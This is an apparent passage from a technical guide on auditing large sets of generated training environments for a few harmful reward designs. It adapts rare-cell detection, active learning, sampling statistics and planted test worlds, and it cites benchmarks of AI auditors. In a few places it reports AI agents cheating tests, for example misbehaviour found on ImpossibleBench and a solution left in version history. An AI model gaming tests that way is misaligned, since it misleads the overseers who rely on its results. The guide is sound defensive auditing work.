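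The choice of features can matter as much as the search method. *CellBRF* (2023) made one of two cell lines rare, at 1% to 5% of the mixture, then selected genes in several ways and ranked the cells by rareness after each selection. With its own selection method, almost all the top-ranked cells came from the rare line, and the other methods did worse. *SCA* (2023) changes the dimension reduction instead, and reports recovering immune cell types that existing pipelines miss. An auditor who sees nothing unusual on a map might therefore gain more from changing the description or embedding than from trying another clustering algorithm.

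### Searching inside each cluster

CellSIUS, the method that Wegmann and colleagues developed, starts from a finished set of coarse clusters and does the following in each one:

1. Find genes whose expression divides the cluster's cells into a low group and a high group.
2. Keep a gene only if its average in the high group is at least twice its average outside the cluster, ignoring cells with a count of zero.
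3. Collect the remaining genes into sets whose expression rises and falls together.
4. Average each set's expression in every cell, and use that average to divide the cluster's cells into subgroups.

On the set of 3,989 cells, CellSIUS started from six clusters and recovered both missing lines, plus a small subgroup of a common line. It also lists the genes that define each subgroup, so a biologist can check whether the subgroup makes sense.

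The comparison in step 2 removes many false alarms, because technical quirks tend to affect the same genes in every cluster. But it can also remove a rare type that is spread over several clusters, because its genes are just as active in its members in other clusters. Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest merging the most similar clusters and running CellSIUS again.

*Sub-Cluster Identification through Semi-Supervised Optimization of Rare-Cell Silhouettes (SCISSORS) in single-cell RNA-sequencing* (2023) describes a method that re-clusters only the broad clusters that look mixed. Users choose these partly by their median silhouette score, since a low median suggests a mixed cluster. Five harmful worlds in a cluster of 500 would barely affect the median, so an auditor would do better to re-cluster every large cluster.

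### Recall and false alarms on known mixtures

Wegmann and colleagues compared CellSIUS with GiniClust2 and with RaceID3, which looks for outlier cells inside each cluster. In a simulation, they added between 2 and 100 rare cells to two groups of 500 ordinary ones and raised the expression of 20 genes in the rare cells.

They also mixed real cells from three lines: 100 from HEK293, 100 from Ramos, and 2, 5 or 10 from Jurkat. To make the Jurkat cells harder to find, they replaced up to 99.5% of their gene values with values from Ramos cells. All three methods still found most of the rare cells, except that GiniClust2 had trouble with groups of two. The methods differed much more in how many of the cells they flagged were actually rare.

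| Method | Rare cells found, simulation | Ordinary cells flagged, simulation | Flags that were correct, real cells |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CellSIUS | All, in groups larger than 2 | 0% | 88.4% |
| GiniClust2 | None | 0% | 51.6% |
| RaceID3 | About half | 5% | 15.6% |

An auditor can't apply the last column directly to 100,000 worlds, because the Jurkat cells made up between 1% and 5% of their mixtures. The false alarm rate is a better guide. At RaceID3's rate of 5%, the audit would flag about 5,000 ordinary worlds, five times the review budget of 1,000. Even a method with no false alarms among 1,000 ordinary cells could still have a true rate of about 0.3%, which would flag about 300 ordinary worlds. These results also come from the CellSIUS developers' tests of their own method, which did less well when other people tested it.

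### Ranking by outlier score

An auditor can score each item by how isolated it is instead of forming groups, then read the highest-scoring items first, as with HDBSCAN's GLOSH score. *Discovery of rare cells from voluminous single cell expression data* (Jindal, Gupta and Sengupta, 2018) introduced FiRE, which gives every cell a rareness score within seconds. FiRE repeatedly sorts the cells into buckets by randomly chosen features and gives high scores to cells that keep landing in sparsely filled buckets.

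*scDesign2* (2021) compares FiRE with GiniClust2 on simulated data. FiRE ran at every number of cells, while GiniClust2 failed when there were too few or too many. But GiniClust2 was much more accurate when the rare cells formed a small, clear cluster.

An outlier score that does well in a small test can be of little use in a large set. In *Digital Cell Sorter (DCS)* (2021), researchers mixed 20 cells from blood vessel walls with 1,637 blood cells. Their anomaly score had an AUC of 0.929, which means that about 7% of the blood cells (116) ranked above the average rare cell. At the same AUC in a set of 100,000 worlds, about 7,100 ordinary worlds would rank above each harmful one on average. Some of the 40 harmful worlds might still rank near the top, but the AUC doesn't show how many.

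Outlier scores can also miss a tight group, because its members are close to each other. Suppose again that the 40 harmful worlds lie within 0.1 of one another and at least 0.5 from every other world. If the outlier score is the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, each harmful world scores 0.1 or less and may look more ordinary than a typical delivery world. With the fiftieth-nearest neighbour, each scores at least 0.5. A large neighbourhood makes HDBSCAN miss this group but helps an outlier ranking find it, so it makes sense to run the ranking at several neighbourhood sizes. No size will help much if the 40 worlds lie in the middle of a dense region of ordinary ones.

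### Recent benchmarks

*Revealing the Best Strategies for Rare Cell Type Detection* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on data from several people or animals at once. One of the strongest was scCAD, which splits the cells into many small clusters, merges similar ones and flags those that are both small and distinct. GapClust, which looks for gaps in local density, also did well. On a dataset of 440,000 cells, both had recall above 94% and precision (the share of flags that are correct) above 75%. GiniClust found nearly all the rare cells in that dataset, but its precision was 21%. That could still be good enough for an audit, because finding 40 harmful worlds at that precision would mean reading only about 190 flagged worlds.

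These results are for types that made up roughly 1% of the cells. When Ye and colleagues looked for types below 0.1%, CellSIUS, SCISSORS and scCAD all failed to produce results. scCAD had to create thousands of subclusters and then merge them, which took too long. GapClust and GiniClust finished, but with lower precision than before.

The sixth method is the closest to an audit of embeddings. Ye and colleagues ran an outlier detector called an isolation forest on embeddings from scGPT, a large model trained on cell data. The detector flagged 4,472 of the 440,000 cells, but very few of those were truly rare. They call this an exploratory attempt, so a better embedding or detector might improve the results.

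They also found that pooling samples worked better than searching each one separately, especially after correcting for technical differences between samples. An auditor who receives the 100,000 worlds in ten batches should probably pool them too, since each batch would contain only about four of the harmful worlds.

Results for a newer method, RareQ, vary widely between studies. Fa, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cell neighborhood topology directs rare cell population identification*, link each cell to its nearest neighbours and calculate

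Q = links inside the neighbourhood / all links of the cells in it.

A small, tight group has few links to other cells, so its members have a high Q. In tests by Fa and colleagues, RareQ found 110 of 133 rare cell types in 20 datasets, while scCAD found 53. RareQ was the only method they tested that could find ten rare cells in simulated sets of more than 100,000 cells.

In *REACH*, Jaswanth, Gavin and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results when they ran ten methods on cancer data. They measured average precision, which is 1 if the cancer cells fill the top of a method's ranking and close to 0 if they are scattered through it. In the main test, they mixed the cancer cells with cells from various tissues. In a harder test, they hid about two cancer cells among 2,000 normal cells of the same broad type.

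| Method | Mixed tissues | Same cell type, 0.1% cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| FiRE | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| CellSIUS | 0.259 | 0.001 |
| RareQ | 0.196 | 0.001 |
| scCAD | 0.130 | 0.001 |
| Ranking by total expression | 0.317 | 0.009 |
| scMalignantFinder, a trained cancer classifier | 0.235 | 1.000 |
| Random order | 0.019 | 0.002 |

FiRE was the best published detector in the main test, but a simple ranking by total expression did about as well. In the harder test, FiRE scored 0.005, which is what a list would get if it ranked the two cancer cells 200th and 400th. That test used only a few samples from one colorectal cancer dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

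These results differ from those of Fa and colleagues partly because the tasks differ. Jaswanth and colleagues count a rare immune cell as a false alarm because it isn't cancer, while Fa and colleagues would count it as a success. An audit has the same difficulty, since most rare types of world are harmless. RareQ also sorts cells into groups and gives every cell in a group the same score. In the harder test it produced only about four distinct scores per 2,000 cells, so ranking cells by score can't single out a cancer cell in a large group.

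In the harder test, scCAD tended to rank normal cells above the cancer cells. Jaswanth and colleagues suggest it picked out small, distinctive groups of normal cells, although they haven't confirmed this. Splitting a cluster of warehouse worlds could go wrong the same way. Frozen-food depots and night shifts might form neat subclusters while the worlds that reward injury stay mixed in with the rest.

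### Choosing which items a person labels

Rare-category detection means finding at least one example of every class with as few labels as possible. It assumes that a person who sees one member can recognise the class. *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) gives the example of an astronomer with a huge set of sky images. Known theories explain 99.9% of the objects, and 99% of the rest are boring anomalies, such as satellite trails, which leaves one useful object in 100,000.

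Their algorithm fits a mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping components. It then shows some items to the expert, adds the expert's labels to the model, and repeats. The expert names each item's class instead of just marking it as interesting or boring, so the model can learn what satellite trails look like and account for them.

A rule that shows the expert the items that fit the whole model worst can miss a small group. Pelleg and Moore demonstrate this with 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 points in a small circle. The rule picks the tips of the X and none of the points in the circle, because those are quite ordinary compared with the whole set. The expert would have to label nearly all the extreme points before reaching the circle.

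Their alternative, Interleave, lists the items that belong mainly to each component, starting with the worst fits, and takes one item from each list in turn. An extra background component, for points that fit no other component, supplies 20 items per cycle. In the example, Interleave selected two points from the circle, which was enough for the model to separate the classes. In a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects, it found a class with only 24 members after 250 labels. A random sample of 250 would have about a 0.4% chance of including any of them.

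He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, look for places where the density of items changes sharply. Their method needs an estimate of the rare class's share, p. In a set of n items, it works as follows:

1. Calculate K = np, the expected size of the rare class.
2. Measure the distance from every item to its K-th nearest neighbour, and let r′ be the smallest of these distances.
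3. Count the items within r′ of each item i, and call the count nᵢ.
4. Give each item the score sᵢ = max(nᵢ − nⱼ), taken over all items j within a distance t × r′, where t starts at 1.
5. Ask a person to label the item with the highest score. If it isn't from the rare class, increase t by 1 and recalculate the scores.

Because the score depends on a difference in density, a dense region doesn't score highly if its neighbours are equally dense. The rare class can also overlap with a common one, as long as it is compact and the common class varies smoothly around it. He and Carbonell report these label counts for finding every class:

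| Data | Size of rarest class | Density change | Interleave | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, 1,010 items | 10 | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Abalone, 4,177 items | about 14 | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Shuttle, 4,515 items | about 6 | 87 | 140 | 512 |

The Interleave figures may depend on the set-up, since Pelleg and Moore found random sampling was the best long-term strategy on Abalone. Both real datasets are also small, with seven or nine features.

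He and Carbonell prove that, under certain conditions, their search will reach items with at least a one in three chance of belonging to the rare class. One condition is that n must be at least

ln(3/δ) / (2p²),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For p = 0.0004 and δ = 0.05, that is about 12.8 million worlds, so the guarantee doesn't cover a set of 100,000. It didn't cover their simulated set either, which would have needed about 21,000 items, and the method still found the rare class with three labels.

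### Three searches for the 40 harmful worlds

Suppose HDBSCAN has labeled 20,000 of the 100,000 worlds as noise, including all 40 harmful ones, because the minimum cluster size was 50. The auditor can run HDBSCAN again on the noise alone, with a minimum cluster size of 15 and min_samples at 10. If the 40 are close together, they can now form a cluster. Using a minimum of 15 on the whole set might also reveal them, but could produce up to 6,666 clusters, compared with at most 1,333 from the noise.

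A second pass also gives her a chance to repeat the dimension reduction on a smaller set, in which the harmful worlds have a larger share. The formula p(1 − p)d² shows how much the harmful feature then contributes to the variance:

| Worlds in the second pass | Harmful worlds | Contribution to variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole set, 100,000 | 40 | 0.0004d² |
| Noise, 20,000 | 40 | 0.002d² |
| One cluster, 3,000 | 40 | 0.013d² |
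| One cluster, 340 | 40 | 0.10d² |
| One cluster, 500 | 5 | 0.01d² |

Re-clustering inside a large cluster therefore helps more than re-clustering the noise. It also removes differences that dominate the whole set, such as whether a world is a warehouse or a hospital. If all 40 harmful worlds are in one warehouse cluster, re-clustering it has a reasonable chance of separating them. But if ten clusters contain four each, she would need a minimum group size of four or less in every cluster, and most of the resulting groups would be meaningless. She could instead borrow from Interleave and read the two worst-fitting worlds in each of 500 clusters, which would use her whole review budget of 1,000 worlds. This works only if the harmful worlds fit their clusters badly.

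For a density-change search, she would set K to 40. Suppose r′ is 0.1, and each harmful world has about 40 worlds within that distance. If an ordinary world just outside the group has 5, the harmful worlds score about 35. In a denser but more even part of the map, where the counts range from 25 to 30, no world scores more than 5. The search would select the harmful group first, even if HDBSCAN had absorbed it into a large cluster.

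Near-copies can misdirect this search. If the generator made 300 puzzle worlds that lie within 0.02 of each other, r′ falls to 0.02 or less. A harmful world may have only two or three neighbours within that distance, so the search goes to the puzzle worlds instead. After looking at one puzzle world, the auditor can set the other copies aside and recalculate r′. She shouldn't delete near-copies without looking at one, because the 40 harmful worlds may themselves be near-copies made by a single faulty template.

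She also won't know that K should be 40. He and Carbonell found that errors of up to 20% in the assumed shares made little difference, but an auditor's guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It would be safer to divide the budget among several values of K, such as 10, 40 and 160.

Finding one harmful world counts as success in rare-category detection, but in this example it gives a recall of only 2.5%. To find the others, she can read that world's nearest neighbours. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, restrict the search to neighbours of items that people have already labelled, which makes it practical for sets of billions of items.

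### Marker genes and reward rules

Biologists have an advantage because a cell type usually differs from others in many genes, called marker genes, and sequencing measures each gene separately. Even after Wegmann and colleagues replaced 99.5% of the Jurkat cells' values, 230 genes remained unchanged. This advantage may not carry over to generated worlds, because a harmful world may differ from a harmless one in a single line of reward code.

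If the description omits that line, none of these methods can distinguish the two worlds. The harder test by Jaswanth and colleagues is probably the closest match to this situation. Only one method succeeded there, a classifier already trained to recognise cancer, much as a rubric scorer starts with a description of the harm. Prior training wasn't always enough, since another classifier, trained to separate cancer cells from mixed tissues, scored 1.000 in the main test and 0.001 in the harder one.

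For worlds written in code, an auditor can list the events that change the reward and use them like marker genes. Each world then has a row of numbers, such as +4 for a delivery, −1 for a delay and +2 for hitting a person. A column that is zero in all but 40 worlds has a very high Gini index, and the CellSIUS steps could pick out those worlds inside a warehouse cluster. The auditor would have to skip the comparison with other clusters in step 2, because harmful worlds in hospitals and streets may have the same +2. She would also need to group event names by meaning first, because the generator may use different names for the same event, such as "impact" and "contact".

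The table works less well when the harm comes from something missing. In the insulin delivery example, the reward has no term for what happens to the patients, and neither do the rewards in thousands of harmless delivery worlds. CellSIUS would not flag these worlds because it looks for genes with raised expression. For video worlds, she would have to build the table from the scoring model's instructions or from staged harmful episodes.

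## Sampling the residual and planting test worlds

If a search finds no harmful worlds, it may have missed them, or there may be none. Random sampling puts an upper limit on how many harmful worlds could remain, and planting known test worlds shows how often the pipeline loses them. Reviewers still have to look at each world they receive and notice what is wrong with it.

### What a fixed number of draws can show

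If a type makes up a share q of a set, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose all 40 harmful worlds are in a noise set of 5,000, so that q is 0.008. A sample of 300 then includes at least one about 91% of the time. If the noise set has 40,000 worlds, which is about the same proportion classed as noise as for the Moltbook comments, q is 0.001 and even a sample of 1,000 includes one only about 63% of the time. If HDBSCAN put all 40 in large clusters, q is zero and no sample of the noise will include any of them.

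On average, the 300 draws find 2.4 of the 40 worlds, a recall of 6%, and the 1,000 draws find one.

If the sample contains no harmful world, the same formula limits how common they can be. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n draws without a find, the share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

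| Draws without a find | Where the auditor sampled | Upper limit on share | Harmful worlds that could remain there |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 300 | Noise set of 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| 1,000 | Noise set of 40,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 1,000 | All 100,000 worlds | 0.3% | 300 |
| 7,500 | All 100,000 worlds | 0.04% | 40 |

Even the first sample can't rule out 40 harmful worlds, and the limits in the first two rows apply only to worlds in the noise. If the reviewer finds one harmful world, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The rule also assumes that she recognises every harmful world she opens. If she recognises only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn), so a reviewer who misses half needs twice as many draws for the same limit.

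*TopicGPT* (2023) uses this kind of calculation to decide how many documents a language model should read before it lists topics. For a corpus whose smallest topics each make up 1%, the paper arrives at 1,100 documents. If there are 100 such topics, a sample of that size has about a 0.2% chance of missing at least one. Keeping the chance that low for 2,500 types that each make up 0.04% would take about 36,000 draws.

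### Dividing the review budget

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the set into parts, called strata, and draws a chosen number from each. The map already supplies useful strata. Suppose 100,000 worlds and a budget of 1,000 divide as follows:

| Stratum | Worlds | Harmful | Draws | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise | 5,000 | 15 | 400 | 70% |
| Suppressed groups | 500 | 10 | 100 | 87% |
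| Poorly fitting cluster members | 10,000 | 10 | 300 | 26% |
| Other cluster members | 84,500 | 5 | 200 | 1% |

The chance of finding at least one harmful world is about 97%, compared with 33% for 1,000 draws from the whole set, and the average number of finds rises from 0.4 to 3.5. These gains depend on guessing correctly where the harmful worlds are. If all 40 were ordinary-looking members of large clusters, the 200 draws there would have only a 9% chance of finding one, and a simple random sample would do much better. It seems sensible to spend most of the budget on the residual but keep some draws for the rest of the set.

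Because the strata have different sampling rates, the auditor has to weight each harmful world she finds before she estimates a total. One found in the noise represents 5,000/400 = 12.5 worlds, and one found in the suppressed groups represents five. If she finds one in the noise, two in the suppressed groups and none in the last stratum, she estimates about 23 harmful worlds in total. That estimate is very uncertain because she drew only 200 worlds from the last stratum. By the rule of three, finding none among them is still consistent with almost 1,270 harmful worlds there.

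She also has to judge the unflagged items for herself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a single-author test of four coding agents, includes a review of 687 agent messages: every run from a special test set, every message in the main set that a program had flagged, and a random fifth of the others. The worksheet for the first pass only had the author confirm or reject the program's flags, so it did not prompt a search for behaviour the program had missed. Further passes showed that the program had flagged only 7 of the 28 messages that the author finally counted as seeking confirmation. The author made some of these passes after learning which condition each message belonged to, and there was no second rater. Still, if a program finds a quarter of the cases at best, an auditor who read only its flags would be badly misled.

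### Estimating the share of unseen types

If the reviewer names the type of every world she reads, her sample can also show how much of the stratum belongs to types she hasn't met. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the estimate for code-breaking:

U ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among n draws (singletons).

A type with share q appears exactly once in n draws with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that n − 1 draws miss the type and the next draw hits it. Summing over all types gives the chance that the latest draw is a type the reviewer hasn't seen before.

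Suppose she reads ten worlds and finds four deliveries, three navigation tasks, an auction, a rescue and a card game. Three types appear once, so U is 3/10, and about 30% of the stratum probably belongs to types she hasn't seen. If she reads 300 worlds from a noise set of 5,000 and 24 types appear once, U is 8%, so about 380 of the 4,700 unread worlds probably belong to types she hasn't seen.

Those 380 could belong to one unseen type or to hundreds, and all of them could be harmless. The estimate also depends on how finely she divides the types. If she files a world that rewards collisions under "deliveries", it can't count as a singleton. The estimate can't detect 40 harmful worlds in the noise set, because they make up 0.8% of the set and the standard error is at least 1.6 percentage points. It is more useful for deciding when to stop reading a stratum. If U falls from 8% to 1% as she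 reads, reading more of that stratum will turn up few new types, and she can move to another.

### Planting worlds with known harms

Checking a tool's findings doesn't measure what it missed. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), reviewers accepted most of an agent's findings and added none of their own. The paper notes that the reviewers were judging the agent's list, so discovery needed a separate check. That check compared the agent with people searching for the same scholars' profiles. In one comparison both had a recall of 0.82, and in the other the people had 0.85 and the agent 0.76. But recall was measured against a pooled list, so a profile that every search missed didn't lower anyone's score.

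An auditor can try to estimate how many harmful worlds were missed from the overlap between two searches. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ harmful worlds, with m in common, the total is roughly n₁n₂/m. For n₁ = 24, n₂ = 20 and m = 16, that gives 30. The estimate assumes that a world missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. If ten more harmful worlds have descriptions that omit the reward, two searches of the descriptions both miss them, and the estimate stays at 30 when the true total is 40.

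Planting avoids this problem because the auditor knows the total. Before the pipeline runs, a colleague adds worlds with known harms and keeps a secret list of them. Planted recall is the share of these worlds that reaches a reviewer.

A useful test varies both the size of the planted groups and their similarity to common worlds. Groups of 5, 15, 40 and 100 would fall on both sides of a minimum cluster size of 15 and an aggregation threshold of 50. Similarity could have three levels:

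| Similarity to common worlds | Planted world | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An arena where the stated task is to run people over | A failure in clustering, naming or suppression |
| Medium | A warehouse delivery with one mention of a bonus for hitting workers | The embedding or cluster name lost a minor detail |
| High | A copy of an existing warehouse world with one changed line of reward code | The description probably left out the reward |

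Four sizes at three levels make 12 groups and 480 worlds, or about 0.5% of a set of 100,000. If all the groups reward the same harm, they may form one large cluster and make one another easier to find. To avoid this, the colleague can have each group reward a different harm, or spread the groups over several runs. One group per combination gives only a yes or a no, which is little information about the miss rate. Even if ten groups of the same kind all reach a reviewer, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

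The colleague should record where each planted world was lost. Suppose 40 high-similarity worlds enter the pipeline and 36 pass the admission filters, but only nine of those have descriptions that mention the harmful reward. If six reach a reviewer, planted recall is 15%. A smaller minimum cluster size would do little about the 27 worlds lost at the description step, but describing the reward code separately might recover some of them.

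The reviewers shouldn't know which worlds are planted or how many there are, because they might search harder than usual if they did. The colleague also has to check that each planted world rewards the harm, and remove them all before training starts, because training on them could teach the agent to hurt people.

### Why planted recall is probably too high

Planted worlds may be easier to find than real faults. Someone who writes a harmful world on purpose is likely to make the harm clear, and worlds from the same person or template may be similar enough to cluster neatly. Real faults can be scattered and poorly described. The planted set also contains only harms that somebody thought of.

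Using the original generator to write the planted worlds would remove some of these clues. Basing them on faults from earlier training runs, such as a solution left in a project's version history, would make them more realistic. Even so, recall on planted worlds probably overstates recall on real ones. If the pipeline loses most of the planted worlds, it needs work, but finding 90% of them is only moderate evidence that it would find 90% of the real ones.

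Recall can also vary widely with the kind of fault. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted 44 types of visible or physical fault in 3D worlds to train an automatic auditor. They had Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model from Google, look for the faults with private hints about where each type tends to occur. In the worlds that run in a browser, 31% of its attempts ended in an accurate report with adequate evidence. The share was 98% for sudden changes of daylight and 11% for objects that a player could walk through. An average over planted worlds therefore depends heavily on which faults the colleague chose.

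The same project shows that real faults can get mixed up with the planted ones. Yang and colleagues generated 55 of these worlds and ran physical and visual checks on them before planting any faults. Models that audited the worlds still reported problems with objects other than the planted ones. After a vision model confirmed the reports from close-up images, the team had to remove 123 objects from 45 of the 55 worlds. Scoring the reports only against the planted list would have counted many real faults as false alarms.

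### Published tests on text and transcripts

Planting is an established way to test topic models. In *A new evaluation framework for topic modeling algorithms based on synthetic corpora*, Shi, Gerlach and colleagues (2019) generated texts with a known topic for every word and measured how well several models recovered those topics. They found signs of an "undetectable phase", in which the planted structure was too weak for the models to find. High-similarity harmful worlds could be undetectable in the same way.

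*A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (2020) compares models against reference lists of real topics, which it divides into four size classes. On the biological texts, probabilistic models had trouble with the smaller topics. An auditor could likewise report recall of planted worlds by size class.

No one seems to have published a test that plants small groups in agent transcripts or generated worlds and follows them through embedding, clustering and naming to a human reviewer. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) is probably the closest, but it used known misbehaviour that was already in the data. Its tool summarises each action an agent takes, embeds the summary and reduces the embedding to two dimensions. It then looks for places where one group of episodes is dense and the others are sparse. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or one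 model on possible and impossible tasks.

They counted how many actions a reviewer would read before the first confirmed case:

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dense areas first, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN fitted to the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On ImpossibleBench, where the only way to pass is to cheat, misbehaviour made up 1.1% of the actions. If the actions are read in random order, it takes an average of 1/q actions to reach the first case of misbehaviour, where q is the share of actions that are misbehaviour. For ImpossibleBench that is about 91 actions, which matches the result. At a share of 0.04%, it would be 2,500.

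The HDBSCAN results are better than an auditor should expect, because Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each dataset. Those sizes were 128, 256 and 2, so an auditor without the answers could easily choose badly. Even with the best size, HDBSCAN did worse than random order on SWE-bench.

An auditor could compare two versions of a world generator in the same way. This would help if the newer version makes more harmful worlds, but not if both make them equally often. Zhong and colleagues also warn that misbehaviour in very few episodes may not form a visible cluster. The lowest share they report is more than 25 times the 0.04% share of the 40 harmful worlds, so their results don't show how well the tool would work at that rate.

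A test should also count false alarms. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which language models propose general patterns in another model's behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. To reduce this, they used half the budget to find patterns and the other half to test them with new queries. The test converts each pattern's evidence into an e-value, which is roughly what a gambler would have after betting one dollar against the claim that the pattern doesn't exist. If K patterns are tested and the acceptable share of false patterns is α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least K/(αk), and accepts the top k patterns.

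With 20 patterns and α at 0.1, a single accepted pattern needs an e-value of at least 200, but five accepted together need only 40 each. The method reduced the share of false discoveries to about the 10% target, but it also lost an average of 36% of the true ones. In an audit, it suits general claims such as "the generator rewards collisions in over 1% of street worlds". A reviewer who has read one world and confirmed its harmful reward doesn't need a statistical test to report it.

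### Finding faults inside a world

Sending a world to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer recognises the problem. In *WorldAuditBench*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this step with 213 tasks in 13 interactive 3D environments, including a house, a subway and a medieval village. They planted one fault by hand in each task, and at least two people who hadn't built the task had to confirm that the fault was visible and matched its description.

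The faults fall into five families. Static faults include floating objects, and interactive ones include walls a player can walk through. Spatial faults depend on viewpoint or distance, or involve the wrong shadow or material. Temporal faults are unexplained changes, such as a plant that vanishes after the visitor leaves. Semantic faults are things that don't fit the setting, such as a vending machine in an ancient market.

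An AI auditor gets a description of the scene, a hint about the type of fault and a worked example from another scene. It has 40 actions to move, look, touch things or wait, and then submits a report with screenshots. GPT-6 Astra judges whether the report identifies the planted fault. On a set of reports written by people, its verdicts matched human verdicts 92% of the time.

| Auditor | All | Static | Interactive | Spatial | Temporal | Semantic |
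|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 83.4% | 89.8% | 81.3% | 76.3% | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.3% | 59.3% | 29.3% | 45.1% | 12.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 49.2% | 22.0% | 29.4% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.2% | 35.6% | 19.5% | 29.4% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 74.6% | 43.9% | 64.7% | 20.0% | 63.6% |
| Six small explorers with a Gemini 4 Argon review | 55.9% | 81.4% | 46.3% | 56.9% | 22.5% | 63.6% |

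The last two rows come from Yang and colleagues, who ran their auditors on the same tasks in November 2026. The human participants were about ten computer science students, who had up to ten minutes per task. The budget of 1,000 used so far assumes five minutes per world, which may therefore be too short for worlds that a reviewer has to explore.

The models often miss faults that their own exploration has exposed. According to people who watched the recordings, GPT-6 Astra's exploration exposed the fault in 68% of tasks, but the model succeeded in only 42%. In one failed audit by Gemini 3.8 Flash, a bench floated about 60 centimetres above its support, but the model reported that an advertising column was floating and that the benches were fine. In another, a poster disappeared, and the model instead reported the normal rotation of nearby advertisements. It also returned to a room where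 a plant had vanished and failed to detect the change, because it lacked clear before-and-after views of the plant.

On the 126 tasks built with the Unreal game engine, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 15.9% of the faults without the usual hint and example, and 33.3% with them. Allowing it 60 actions instead of 40 raised the figure only to 34.9%. Jiang and colleagues also planted two or three faults in some scenes and told the model how many there were. It found about 30% of these faults, and it found every fault in the scene in only 5 of 84 runs. A reviewer who confirms one harmful reward should therefore keep checking the same world.

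The benchmark can't measure how often these auditors raise false alarms, because every task contains a fault and a correct finding still counts when the report also contains wrong ones. The faults are also all visible or physical, so the benchmark doesn't test for a world that looks perfect but rewards collisions. The interactive family is probably the closest, since an auditor has to walk into the wall to discover that it isn't solid, just as someone may have to hit a pedestrian to see the score rise.

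Yang and colleagues separate three steps:

P(found) = P(in view) × P(triggered | in view) × P(recognised | triggered).

One of their small explorers triggered 65.7% of the faults. If each of six explorers had an independent 65.7% chance of triggering every fault, together they would trigger 1 − (1 − 0.657)⁶, or 99.8%. They actually triggered 88.3%. Some faults are much harder to reach than others, and all the explorers start in the same place with the same training. Repeated inspections of one world therefore trigger fewer faults than this formula predicts. Even so, more faults were missed in recognition than in exploration, because the final review identified only 58% of the triggered faults.

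The combined system costs about $0.69 per world, against $3.22 for Gemini 4 Argon alone. Checking 1,000 worlds this way would cost around $690, so it could be a reasonable first pass before human review, but it would be risky as the only check. If an agent recognised harmful worlds as rarely as Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised faults without hints, a clean sample of 1,000 would put the upper bound on their share at 3/159, or 1.9%, instead of 0.3%. A set of 100,000 could then still contain about 1,900 harmful worlds.

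### What an audit report should disclose

Some studies already publish part of the necessary information. Yüce and colleagues give the number of outliers for every setting they tried. *OmicsBench* (2026), which clusters the failures of AI agents on biology tasks, reports using HDBSCAN with leaf selection and a minimum cluster size of 60. Its 15 clusters hold 54% of the failed attempts, so the other 46% are in no cluster.

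*OmicsBench* also reports three clusters that its researchers set aside. Two were tool outages, with 221 and 158 attempts. The third combined attempts that ran out of time with attempts from one task that used the wrong version of a genome. Without that note, a reader could not know that the algorithm had merged two unrelated problems.

For an audit of generated worlds, the report should include at least these fields:

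| Field | What to report | Example for 100,000 worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise share | Original noise labels before any reassignment, with the clustering settings | 5,000 worlds (5%), minimum cluster size 15, min_samples 10 |
| Suppressed count | Groups and worlds below the threshold, and the threshold itself | 20 groups with 500 worlds, threshold 50 |
| Merges | Groups and noise worlds moved into other clusters after clustering | 12 groups with 310 worlds, no noise reassigned |
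| Review budget | Draws and finds in each stratum, time per world, and who or what did the review | 400 noise, 100 suppressed, 300 poorly fitting, 200 other; one person, five minutes each |
| Planted recall | Planted worlds that reached a reviewer and that the reviewer recognised, by group size and similarity | Groups of 40: 36 reached and 33 recognised at low similarity, 6 and 4 at high similarity |

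The two numbers in the last row should stay separate. If 36 of the 40 planted worlds reach a reviewer but she recognises only 12 of them, the developer needs better inspection. If only six reach her, the developer needs to change the pipeline.
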